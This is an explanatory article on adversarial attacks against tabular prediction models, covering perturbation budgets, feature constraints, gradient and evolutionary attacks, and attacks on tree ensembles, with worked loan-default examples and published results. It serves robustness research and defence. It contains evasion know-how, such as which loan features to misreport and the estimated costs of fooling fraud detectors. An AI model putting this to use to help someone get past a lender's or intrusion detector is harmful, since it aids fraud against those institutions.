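# Adversarial training for tabular prediction models: feature perturbation, robustness and the cost to clean accuracy

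## What tabular models are and why a small input change can alter a prediction

A tabular model predicts an outcome from one row of a table. Lenders use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, security teams to spot malicious network traffic, and hospitals to estimate a patient's risk. A slight change to one or two entries in a row is sometimes enough to reverse the prediction. One remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer alters rows to increase the model's error, keeps their original outcomes, and trains the model on them. A model trained this way can become less accurate on ordinary rows.

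### Rows, features and labels

In tabular data, each row describes one case, and each column holds one feature, a property such as income or age. The label is the outcome the model has to predict. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical table of 396,030 loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, with 28 features and a label recording whether the borrower repaid or the lender wrote the loan off. Predicting a class like this is called classification, and predicting a quantity, such as the size of a loss, is called regression.

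Numerical features are measurements or counts. Categorical features identify a group, such as a country or a product type, and most models need them converted to numbers, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Ordinal encoding assigns numbers in sequence, which suits categories with a natural order. Niewzwaag and colleagues mapped Lending Club's risk sub-grades, A1 to G5, to the numbers 1 to 35, but used one-hot columns for loan purpose, which has no natural order.

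Numerical features arrive on very different scales, so analysts usually rescale them. Standardisation subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of 0.3 is 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. Min-max scaling maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. The choice of scaling determines how large a "small" change is in the original units. In the raw Lending Club table, annual income has a standard deviation of about $61,600 and a maximum of about $8.7 million. A shift of 0.1 would be roughly $6,200 on the standardised scale and $870,000 on the min-max scale, which is one reason Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling.

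### Three families of model

Logistic regression is the simplest common model for yes-or-no labels. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, the usual cut-off between the two classes.

A neural network passes the features through several layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums and applies a non-linear function to each, so the network can fit curved relationships and interactions between features.

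A boosted tree model combines many small decision trees. Each tree tests a row's features against thresholds, such as whether the debt ratio exceeds 0.35, until the row reaches a leaf with a fixed value. Boosting fits the trees one at a time, each to the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up their leaf values. Rescaling a feature makes no difference to a tree because the thresholds are rescaled with it. The student-outcome study *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) therefore standardised its features for logistic regression and a neural network but gave the tree models raw values.

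All three families remain in use. The public benchmark TabArena compares them with a newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model, which is pretrained, takes labelled rows as context and predicts new rows without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes TabArena as 51 datasets drawn from 1,053 candidates. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) counts seven tabular foundation models among the benchmark's entrants.

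### Two accuracies and a budget

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test rows that the model predicts correctly. An attack is a procedure that searches for an altered version of a row that the model gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test rows that the model predicts correctly after a stated attack has altered them within a stated limit.

Accuracy on clean or attacked data is hard to interpret without knowing the class balance and which rows the study counted. About a fifth of the Lending Club loans ended in default, so a model that predicted repayment for every loan would reach a clean accuracy of about 80%. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked only the critical class, such as phishing links, rejected loans or botnet traffic, where someone gains from a wrong prediction. If the model already misclassified a row, they left the row unchanged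 and counted it as an error.

Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the attack. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions from four features. Its clean accuracy on 1,000 test rows was 99.3%. One attack reduced accuracy to 11.3%, while another found no successful changes and left it at 99.3%. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better search within the same limit could only lower it. The attack that reduced accuracy to 11.3% could swap the connection's protocol and state for other categories, and neither swap is small in the ordinary sense.

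The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to a row. A norm measures the size of a change by reducing the list of feature changes to a single number. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm takes the largest absolute change. If three features each move by 0.3, the change measures 0.9 in L1, 0.52 in L2 and 0.3 in L-infinity. Swapping one category for another in one-hot columns turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so it measures 2 in L1, 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity.

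Simonetto and colleagues define the permitted changes as every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which the altered row x + δ still satisfies the feature constraints, the rules that make a row valid. These altered rows form the perturbation set. This setup assumes that the true label does not change, which may not hold for tabular data. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature differs, but refusing the loan may now be the correct decision.

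### A model with three features

Suppose a logistic model predicts default from three standardised features, with weights of 1.6 on the debt ratio, −0.9 on income and 0.2 on card utilisation. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.5. One applicant has a score of 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.668, and can misreport each feature by up to 0.3.

Understating the debt ratio by 0.3 lowers the score by 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 and the probability to 0.555, which is still a refusal. Also overstating income by 0.3 lowers the score by another 0.27, to −0.05. The probability is then 0.488, and the decision reverses. Understating card utilisation too lowers the score by another 0.06 and the probability to 0.473.

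The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. A change δ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d. If no feature may move by more than ε, each term can contribute at most ε|w_j|, and it does so when the feature moves the full distance in the direction set by the sign of its weight. Nothing stops every term from reaching its limit at once, so

largest score shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

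In the example this is 0.3 × 2.7 = 0.81. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the rule for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and pointed out that it is exact for logistic regression. The rule also gives the smallest budget that can bring a row to the cut-off, which is the size of the row's score divided by ‖w‖₁. For this applicant that is 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26.

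Each feature's share of the worst shift is its share of the total weight: 59% for the debt ratio, 33% for income and 7% for card utilisation. If the lender verified the debt ratio independently, so that the applicant could not misstate it, the budget needed for a reversal would rise from 0.26 to 0.64. Verifying card utilisation instead would raise it only to 0.28. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed a different route to fragility, in which thousands of pixels each add a tiny amount until the total is large. A table with a few dozen columns offers much less room for that kind of accumulation, and a handful of large weights matters correspondingly more. (Weights are comparable in this way only if the features share a scale.)

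The norm determines the most damaging use of a given budget:

| Budget of 0.3 in | Most damaging change | Largest score shift | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | All of it on the debt ratio | 0.48 | 0.555 |
| L2 | Spread in proportion to the weights | 0.55 | 0.536 |
| L-infinity | Every feature by 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.473 |

Only the L-infinity budget reverses the decision, although all three carry the same number.

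A neural network has no single weight for each feature. The rule instead uses the slope of the score with respect to each feature at the given row, which makes it an approximation that holds for small ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation because it found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces. The approximation is still useful for finding damaging changes, but it is a poor guide to how much they alter the score.

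The rule doesn't help with boosted trees, because their score is flat almost everywhere. A small change has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, where the score jumps. If an applicant's debt ratio is just above a threshold that many of the trees share, a tiny reduction may be enough to change the prediction.

### Noise, error and manipulation

A row's values can change through random noise, data errors or deliberate manipulation. Random noise, such as rounding or imprecise measurement, pushes features in no particular direction. Data errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, may be large, but nobody chose them for their effect on the model. Deliberate manipulation pushes features in a chosen direction, which makes the worst case very different from the average one. If each feature in the example moves independently by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, the shifts tend to cancel and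 the decision reverses about once in 280 draws, whereas an applicant who chooses the direction of each change can reverse it every time.

The contrast between random and designed changes is just as stark for images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Changes designed against the classifier, about one-sixteenth as strong as the noise, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

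In that comparison, the deliberate changes did more damage even though the random noise was larger. Random changes can do as much damage if they are large enough by comparison. On the Lending Club data, Niewzwaag and colleagues started from a logistic regression with 82.3% clean accuracy. An attack that moved a few numerical features by 0.1 on the min-max scale reduced accuracy to 80.1%. Random corruption, which set some numerical values to their minimum or maximum and swapped some categories, reduced it to 79.3%. However, the attack pushed defaulting borrowers towards approval, and the share of defaults that the model caught fell from 75.8% to 65.0%. Under random corruption, the model still caught 73.7% but raised more false alarms. Missed defaults usually cost lenders more than false alarms, so a lender who looked only at accuracy would wrongly judge the random corruption to be the worse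 problem.

Averaging over attacks can be similarly misleading. Silva and colleagues combine several measures into a robustness score out of 100. Their intrusion detector scored 65 when they averaged over the attacks suited to tabular data, but 13 when they counted only the most effective attack for each goal.

### From images to tables

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013 for images that a network misclassifies after barely visible changes. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these errors to the networks' linear behavior and presented a fast way to generate such images. For tabular data, Dyrmishi and colleagues trace the earliest case to a 2018 attack on network intrusion detectors. They name *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) as the first paper to treat attacks on tabular data as a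 general problem.

Ballet and colleagues considered a bank customer who falsifies a loan application. A loan officer would check income closely, so their attack concentrates its changes on features that an expert would consider unimportant. They used each feature's correlation with the label as a substitute for the expert's opinion. On four credit datasets, the attack reversed between 86% and 97% of a neural network's predictions, but its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of an attack without that restriction. The experiment also dropped unordered categories and treated whole-number features as continuous, so some altered rows may not correspond to any application a person could submit.

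The literature has grown since, but not steadily. In early 2025 Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four databases, followed up citations and kept 53 studies containing 61 distinct attacks. One of these studies first appeared in 2018, five in 2019, seven in 2020, twelve in 2021, eight in 2022, eleven in 2023 and nine in 2024. The counts leave out papers mainly about defences, so they understate the work on robustness as a whole. Of the 61 attacks, 58 target classification, so evidence on regression is scarce. While 44 of the 53 studies at least partly considered whether an altered row could exist in practice, only 13 covered all three kinds of limit that the review distinguishes: which features can change, which values each may take, and how the features depend on one another.

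## Choosing which features may change and by how much

In the loan model with three features, the budget needed to reverse the prediction rose from 0.26 to 0.64 when the debt ratio was independently verified. It therefore makes sense to decide which features can change before choosing ε. The next steps are to set each feature's range and type and to record how the features depend on one another. A norm or a cost then limits the total change.

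### Four kinds of rule

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) describes valid rows in loan, phishing, malware and botnet data using four kinds of rules: immutability, boundaries, type and feature relations.

Some features are immutable, meaning that an attacker cannot change them. In the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 of 47 features as immutable because the lender controls them. Niewzwaag and colleagues are stricter with the same lender's data and let the attacker change only six features: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, revolving utilisation (the share of available revolving credit in use), loan purpose and postcode. The choice depends on the lender, and one that gets balances directly from a credit bureau could reasonably treat revolving balance and utilisation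 as immutable too. A feature can also be immutable because the attacker's own aims depend on it. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Android malware, which cannot drop the permissions that its malicious functions need.

Boundaries set a minimum and a maximum for each feature. For the 47 features in the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues used the lowest and highest values in the training data. This is quick, but a single implausibly high or low value widens that feature's allowed range for every example.

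A feature can be continuous, discrete or categorical. A Lending Club loan must run for either 36 or 60 months, and the number of slashes in a web address must be a whole number. If a categorical feature is one-hot encoded, exactly one of its columns must contain a 1.

Relations are the easiest rules to overlook, because every value in a row can look fine on its own. The monthly instalment I, for instance, follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

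I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of $12,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $398.57. If an attack lowers the amount to $11,000 but doesn't change the instalment, the row no longer describes a possible loan, since the instalment should now be $365.36. Simonetto and colleagues found ten such relations between features in the Lending Club data, seven of them non-linear. Of the 14 they found in the phishing data, seven are linear, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the web address containing it. The other seven are if-then rules, such as the rule that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash.

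Niewzwaag and colleagues' gradient attacks leave immutable features unchanged and keep each value valid for its feature's type, but they change income and the debt ratio separately, even though the ratio is debt payments divided by income. If the lender calculates the ratio itself, an applicant who overstates income by 10% also lowers the ratio by about 9%.

In the notation of Simonetto and colleagues, each rule compares two arithmetic expressions, and "and" or "or" can join several comparisons. The expressions can include the row's original values, so a rule can make a feature immutable by requiring its new value to equal the original. If a botnet operator can add connections but not remove them, the rule is that the new count must be at least the original count. Each rule converts into a penalty that measures how far a row is from obeying it. The penalty is max(0, a − b) for a ≤ b and |a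 − b| for a = b. The altered loan above has a penalty of $33.21, while a valid row has a total penalty of zero. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a simpler format, a list of inequalities g(x) ≤ b, and looks for the smallest valid change that reverses the prediction instead of fixing a budget in advance.

Someone has to supply the rules, and documentation is often poor. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reviews the alternatives, including an attack that learns Boolean rules from the data and another, FENCE, that groups dependent features into families and updates the features in each family together. Learned rules can be too strict, because a combination of feature values that never occurs in the training data may still be possible.

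### The real size of ε

Niewzwaag and colleagues set ε to 0.1 after min-max scaling. To convert this into original units, multiply it by the difference between the feature's maximum and minimum. In the raw Lending Club table, the result is as startling for the other numerical features as it is for income:

| Feature | Range in the raw table | Median | Change at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $0 to $8,706,582 | $64,000 | $870,658 |
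| Debt-to-income ratio | 0 to 9,999% | 16.9% | 1,000 percentage points |
| Revolving balance | $0 to $1,743,266 | $11,181 | $174,327 |
| Revolving utilisation | 0 to 892% | 54.8% | 89 percentage points |

The filter for implausible values probably made the changes smaller, but Niewzwaag and colleagues do not report the ranges that remained, so the dollar value of their budget is unknown. If the filter had cut off incomes above $250,000, for example, ε = 0.1 would have allowed changes of up to $25,000, still 39% of the median income.

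Outliers also compress ordinary incomes into a small part of the scale. The middle half of borrowers earn between $45,000 and $90,000, a range that covers only 0.005 of the unfiltered scale. A budget of 0.1 could therefore change almost any borrower's income into almost any other's.

Setting limits in the original units is safer. If the lender thinks applicants might overstate their income by up to 10%, the limit for the median borrower is $6,400, or about 0.0007 on the unfiltered scale. The other features need their own limits, which a single ε cannot provide.

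Categorical features make a perturbation budget harder to set. According to Simonetto and colleagues, the convention is to use L-infinity for continuous features, L1 for binary ones and L2 for a mixture. But the L2 distance between two one-hot categories is always 1.41, however similar the categories are. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that a budget must therefore either severely restrict category swaps or allow numerical features to change too much. If numerical features are min-max scaled, an L2 budget of 1 rules out every swap. A budget of 1.5 permits one, but would also let a numerical feature cross its entire range.

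### Budgets weighted by importance or correlation

Weighting features is one way to give them different limits. Ballet and colleagues steered their attack away from closely checked features by multiplying each feature's change by its importance before measuring the total change. *TabAttackBench* (2025) gives the weight as the absolute value of the feature's Pearson correlation, a measure of linear association that runs from −1 to 1.

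Erdemir and colleagues use the same correlations in the opposite way. They replace the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the developer chooses the matrix Ω. In one version, Ω weights each feature in inverse proportion to its correlation with the label, so more strongly correlated features can move further. A feature with four times the correlation of another can move four times as far, whereas Ballet and colleagues' weights would let it move only a quarter as far.

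The choice can reverse the result. Suppose that in the three-feature loan model the correlations with default are 0.4 for the debt ratio, 0.2 for income and 0.1 for card utilisation, ignoring signs. The table below turns each weighting into separate limits that average 0.3:

| Budget | Debt ratio | Income | Utilisation | Largest score shift | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.473 |
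| Tighter on important features | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.540 |
| Looser on important features | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.406 |

With the tighter limits on important features, the applicant cannot get below the refusal threshold of 0.5. These limits make sense if a loan officer checks the important features. Otherwise, the limits leave out the most damaging changes. The weighting has a mixed record even as a way to avoid notice. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks, three of which had no fixed budget. Of those three, Ballet and colleagues' attack was the most noticeable, and it tended to make larger changes to features with narrow distributions than the other two did.

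Erdemir and colleagues' other main option accounts for correlations between features. It measures a change δ by its Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8, raising both by 0.3 gives a distance of 0.32, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.3 gives 0.95, even though both changes have an L2 norm of 0.42. A limit on Mahalanobis distance therefore allows larger changes when they follow the correlation than when they go against it.

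To compare these budgets, Erdemir and colleagues trained neural networks on altered rows and kept the average L2 size of the changes roughly equal. A network with standard training caught 11.1% of PDF malware files altered by an attack. Training with a uniform budget raised this to 87.4%, and a Mahalanobis budget based on harmless files raised it to 92.9%. The two adversarially trained networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 97.6% and 97.8%. On Twitter spam, the gap depended heavily on the size of the changes. At an average size of 0.1, the Mahalanobis version caught 28.7% of spam altered by a one-step gradient attack and the uniform version caught 24.1%. At an average size of 1, the figures were 81.3% and 40.2%.

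Knowing which features an attacker can change is still valuable. On Windows malware, Erdemir and colleagues also trained a network in which only the features affected by the test attacks could change, and used it as the best case. The Mahalanobis budget based on harmless files didn't use that knowledge, yet it came closest to this network at all but one budget size. However, their argument that the Mahalanobis distance keeps rows realistic assumes normally distributed data, an assumption that fits incomes and account balances poorly.

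### Pricing each change

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the budget should limit how much an attacker can spend rather than the distance between the original and changed inputs. In fraud detection, nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", but the switch costs the fraudster money. They also drop the requirement that the true label stay the same, so any feasible, affordable change that gets past the model counts as an attack.

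The total cost adds up the costs of the individual changes:

cost = Σ over categorical features of mᵢ × ½‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₁ + Σ over numerical features of (cⱼ⁻[xⱼ − x′ⱼ]⁺ + cⱼ⁺[x′ⱼ − xⱼ]⁺).

Here x is the original row and x′ the altered one. For a categorical feature, xᵢ is its block of one-hot columns and mᵢ is the cost of the cheapest available swap. A swap changes the block by 2 in L1 norm, so the factor of ½ makes one swap cost mᵢ. For a numerical feature, cⱼ⁻ and cⱼ⁺ are the costs of lowering and raising it by one unit, which can differ, and [t]⁺ equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise.

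For online payments, Kireev and colleagues estimate that it costs an attacker $0.10 to disguise the device type, $0.20 to use a new email domain and $20 to use a different type of payment card. Budgets of $1, $3 and $10 allow the same changes to a real transaction, because each covers the device and the email but not the card. When the budget rose from $10 to $30, enough for all three changes, the attack's average success rate against three undefended models rose from 45% to 57%.

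The formula works differently during training because Kireev and colleagues let one-hot columns take fractional values, which makes a fast gradient search possible. A $10 budget can then pay for half a change of card, so the model may learn to withstand transactions that nobody could make.

Their prices for home-loan applications range from $0.10 for applying at a different hour to $1,000 for a fake diploma. They also model applicants paying someone with excellent credit to share an account, which costs $10,000 each time and halves the gap between the applicant's credit score and the maximum. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

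These prices are rough estimates, some of them based on darknet markets. Lower bounds are enough for the defender, because a model that withstands attackers at those prices also withstands attackers who have to pay more. Overestimating a price, however, is dangerous. For example, Kireev and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of income costs the applicant a dollar, but if nobody verifies income, an applicant can add $10,000 to the form for free.

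A single budget also doesn't reflect how much the attacker stands to gain from each row. If an attacker wants a profit of at least τ from a row that would bring in g, the budget for that row is g − τ. With τ = $50, a fraudster could spend up to $150 on a $200 transaction and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 one. On the home-loan data, adversarial training with one budget for all rows sometimes let attackers make more profit than they did against an undefended model.

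### Attacks that stay close to the data

Another approach is to learn what valid rows look like instead of writing down rules or prices. He et al. use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers (16 for their census income data), and the decoder rebuilds the row from the list. Their attack changes the compressed numbers, decodes the result and checks the prediction. It then adjusts the change to reduce the correct class's lead over the others while keeping the change small. The decoder picks one category for each categorical feature, so an altered row cannot land partway between two categories. Researchers call such attacks "on-manifold" because the altered rows stay near the region that real data occupy.

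He and colleagues count an altered row as an outlier if its compressed version lies too far from those of the training rows. Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of rows that are not outliers gives its in-distribution success rate. The results below are for a standard neural network:

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Outliers | In-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | One-step gradient | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
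| Census income | Autoencoder | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | One-step gradient | 94.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Phishing | Autoencoder | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German Credit | One-step gradient | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% |
| German Credit | Autoencoder | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

German Credit has only 1,000 rows, too few to train the autoencoder well. The autoencoder reproduced 74% of the categorical values correctly, and the new attack rarely worked. The attack has a clear advantage on the larger datasets, although the comparison favours it because the same autoencoder generates its rows and decides which rows are outliers.

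A row can also be typical without being one that an attacker could produce. The autoencoder attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 features in the census data, and attempts to reduce that average had little effect. Each compressed number can influence many features, so it is hard to hold an immutable feature such as age fixed. The decoder does not guarantee that exact relations, such as the instalment formula, still hold.

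### What goes wrong without constraints

An attack that ignores the constraints on valid data can make a model look much weaker or much stronger than it is. Simonetto and colleagues tested a botnet-detection neural network with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly moves the features in the direction that increases the model's error. It fooled the network on every row, but none of the altered rows was valid. When a mathematical solver repaired the rows, all of them became valid and the network classified every one correctly. The network would therefore have looked defenceless to an evaluator who counted the invalid rows and safe to one who discarded or repaired them. A third attack, which included the constraints in its search, found valid rows that fooled the network in every case.

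Silva and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a boosted-tree intrusion detector with HopSkipJumpAttack, a method designed for images that needs only the model's predictions. Without constraints, the attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into the one-hot columns for the connection's state, which can hold only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues rounded whole-number features and kept one active category per feature, the attack changed 42.9% of the predictions.

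They also developed an adjustment that gives less weight to implausible rows by comparing the size of each change with a threshold. The threshold allows 2 for each categorical feature plus the typical values of the numerical ones, which came to 4.03 with two categorical features. The unconstrained changes had a typical size of 147, so the adjustment reduced their weight to about 0.14%, and the unconstrained result fell from 81.8% to 0.12%. The constrained result stayed at 42.9%. The adjustment filters out broken rows well, but not unrealistic category swaps. Changing both the protocol and the connection state measures only 4, which is below the threshold, so the change counts in full whether or not an intruder could actually make it.

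Even when the bad rows are discounted, a poorly chosen attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In tests by Silva and colleagues, the detector's worst-case robustness score was 13 out of 100 under attacks suited to tabular data. The score was 73, which counts as "robust" on their scale, when they used only unconstrained image attacks.

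## Measuring how far an undefended model falls

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, so it makes sense to start with quick attacks and then try stronger ones. The quickest attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Slower attacks search by trial and error. For tree models, even the first attack needs some form of search.

### One gradient step or many

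The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here y is the true label, and the gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss with respect to each feature. For logistic regression, a single step finds the exact worst case. In a neural network, the slopes change as the features change, so one long step can miss the worst case.

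Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ).

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any row that has left the budget back to the nearest row inside it. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, for example, the projection reduces a change of 0.34 in a feature to 0.30. PGD starts from a random point within the budget. A variant that starts from the original row is called the basic iterative method (BIM).

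PGD's extra steps don't always do more damage than FGSM's single step. Niewzwaag and colleagues measured the damage by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulted loan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repaid one. Both attacks reduced logistic regression's AUC from 0.904 to 0.862, and they left a neural network at 0.872 or 0.873. They left a transformer, a network that weighs features against one another, at 0.868. DeepFool, which treats the model as linear around the row and moves toward the nearest point where the prediction changes, reduced the transformer's AUC further, to 0.856.

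### Keeping the row valid during the search

Constrained PGD (CPGD), an earlier attack by Simonetto and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss, so a good step has to raise the model's error without making the row invalid. In practice it rarely succeeds, and its step size may be one reason. The step size starts at ε/10 and, in the ten-step runs that Simonetto and colleagues used, shrinks tenfold after each step. If each step is as long as its step size, the row can move at most a ninth of the distance the budget allows.

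Their newer attack, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), starts with a step size of 2ε and shrinks it only when progress stalls. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size in either of two cases:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The highest loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size there.

CAPGD also repairs the row after every step by recalculating any feature that a rule defines in terms of others. If a step changes the loan amount, for example, the repair updates the monthly instalment. Inequality rules don't give a formula for recalculating a feature, so the penalties still have to enforce them. CAPGD also adds a quarter of the previous move to each new one, and it runs from both the original row and a random starting point.

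Simonetto and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, the full attack reduced robust accuracy on intensive-care data to 10.2%, but without the adaptive step size it reduced it only to 42.3%. The repair mattered only on the Lending Club data, whose rules include exact formulas such as the one for the instalment. There, TabNet's robust accuracy was 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it.

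### Evolutionary search and the combined attack

MOEVA, another attack by the same group, needs the model's predicted probabilities but not its gradients. It keeps a population of altered versions of a row and creates new ones by combining and randomly changing them. It favours versions that lower the probability of the correct class, stay close to the original and break few rules. In the 2024 experiment, MOEVA created 100 versions in each of 100 generations, or about 10,000 per row.

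The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the rows that CAPGD fails to reverse. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on four datasets: phishing links, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. They trained five kinds of neural network on each:

- TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets the network focus on different features for different rows.
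- RLN learns how strongly to restrain each of its weights.
- STG learns which features to use.
- VIME first learns to reconstruct hidden values.

The perturbation budget was an L2 distance of 0.5, and the attacks altered only critical-class rows that the network had classified correctly. An attack that produced an invalid row counted as a failure. The table shows accuracy on the critical class, in percent, for seven of the twenty combinations. LowProFool is the attack by Ballet and colleagues that favours changes to unimportant features.

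| Data and network | Clean | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
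| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

CAPGD reduced the RLN phishing detector's accuracy to 12.6%, although the detector seemed almost unbreakable when tested only with LowProFool and CPGD within the same budget. Across all twenty combinations, LowProFool succeeded on 3 rows and CPGD on 132. CAPGD succeeded on all of those and on 6,597 more.

On the botnet data, CAPGD found no successful attacks against any of the five networks, so the combined attack's success there came entirely from MOEVA. TabNet's accuracy fell to 0.0% and VIME's to 40.8%. RLN's fell only from 97.8% to 94.0%, but this was because the search was too short. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of generations, RLN and VIME both fell below 40%, and with 1,000 generations they fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG resisted the attack. They may have relied on features that the attacker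 could not change, although the experiment did not test this.

The combined attack is often faster than MOEVA alone, as well as stronger. On the phishing data, CAPGD took about 1 second against RLN, MOEVA took 74 seconds and the combination took 19. On the botnet data, running CAPGD first only added a little time.

Testing an attack at several budgets can expose a weak search. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search would never do worse with it. In *TabAttackBench*, BIM's success rate against a transformer fell as the budget grew, from about 35% to almost 0% on breast-cancer data and from 100% to about 40% on particle-physics data. Reducing the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20 removed the drop. CAA can also do worse with a larger budget. On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy under CAA was 38.5% at a budget of 1 but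 48.9% at a budget of 5.

### Attacking trees

FGSM does nothing to a boosted tree model, because the model's score is piecewise constant and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Robust accuracy measured with FGSM would equal clean accuracy, but that would not show that the model is robust.

The thresholds in a tree ensemble divide the space of possible rows into boxes, and the score is constant inside each box. An attack therefore has to find a nearby box with the wrong prediction. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) finds the exact closest row with a different prediction by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can represent which leaf the row reaches in each tree. The paper also presents a faster, approximate search. On handwritten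 digits, both boosted trees and random forests, which average many separately grown trees, were extremely easy to fool.

Query-based attacks do not use the model's internals. Boundary Attack starts with a heavily altered row that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original while the prediction stays wrong. HopSkipJumpAttack also estimates the direction of the boundary between the classes. When Silva and colleagues made both attacks obey the constraints on tabular data, Boundary Attack produced rows closer to the originals, and enforcing the constraints added little to the running time.

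Some query-based attacks still depend on gradients, including ZOO, which changes features slightly and estimates the gradient from the change in the model's output. On a tree ensemble the output usually doesn't change, so ZOO's results need particular care. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), classifiers for phishing and network intrusion looked more robust under ZOO than under HopSkipJumpAttack, mainly because ZOO had broken down.

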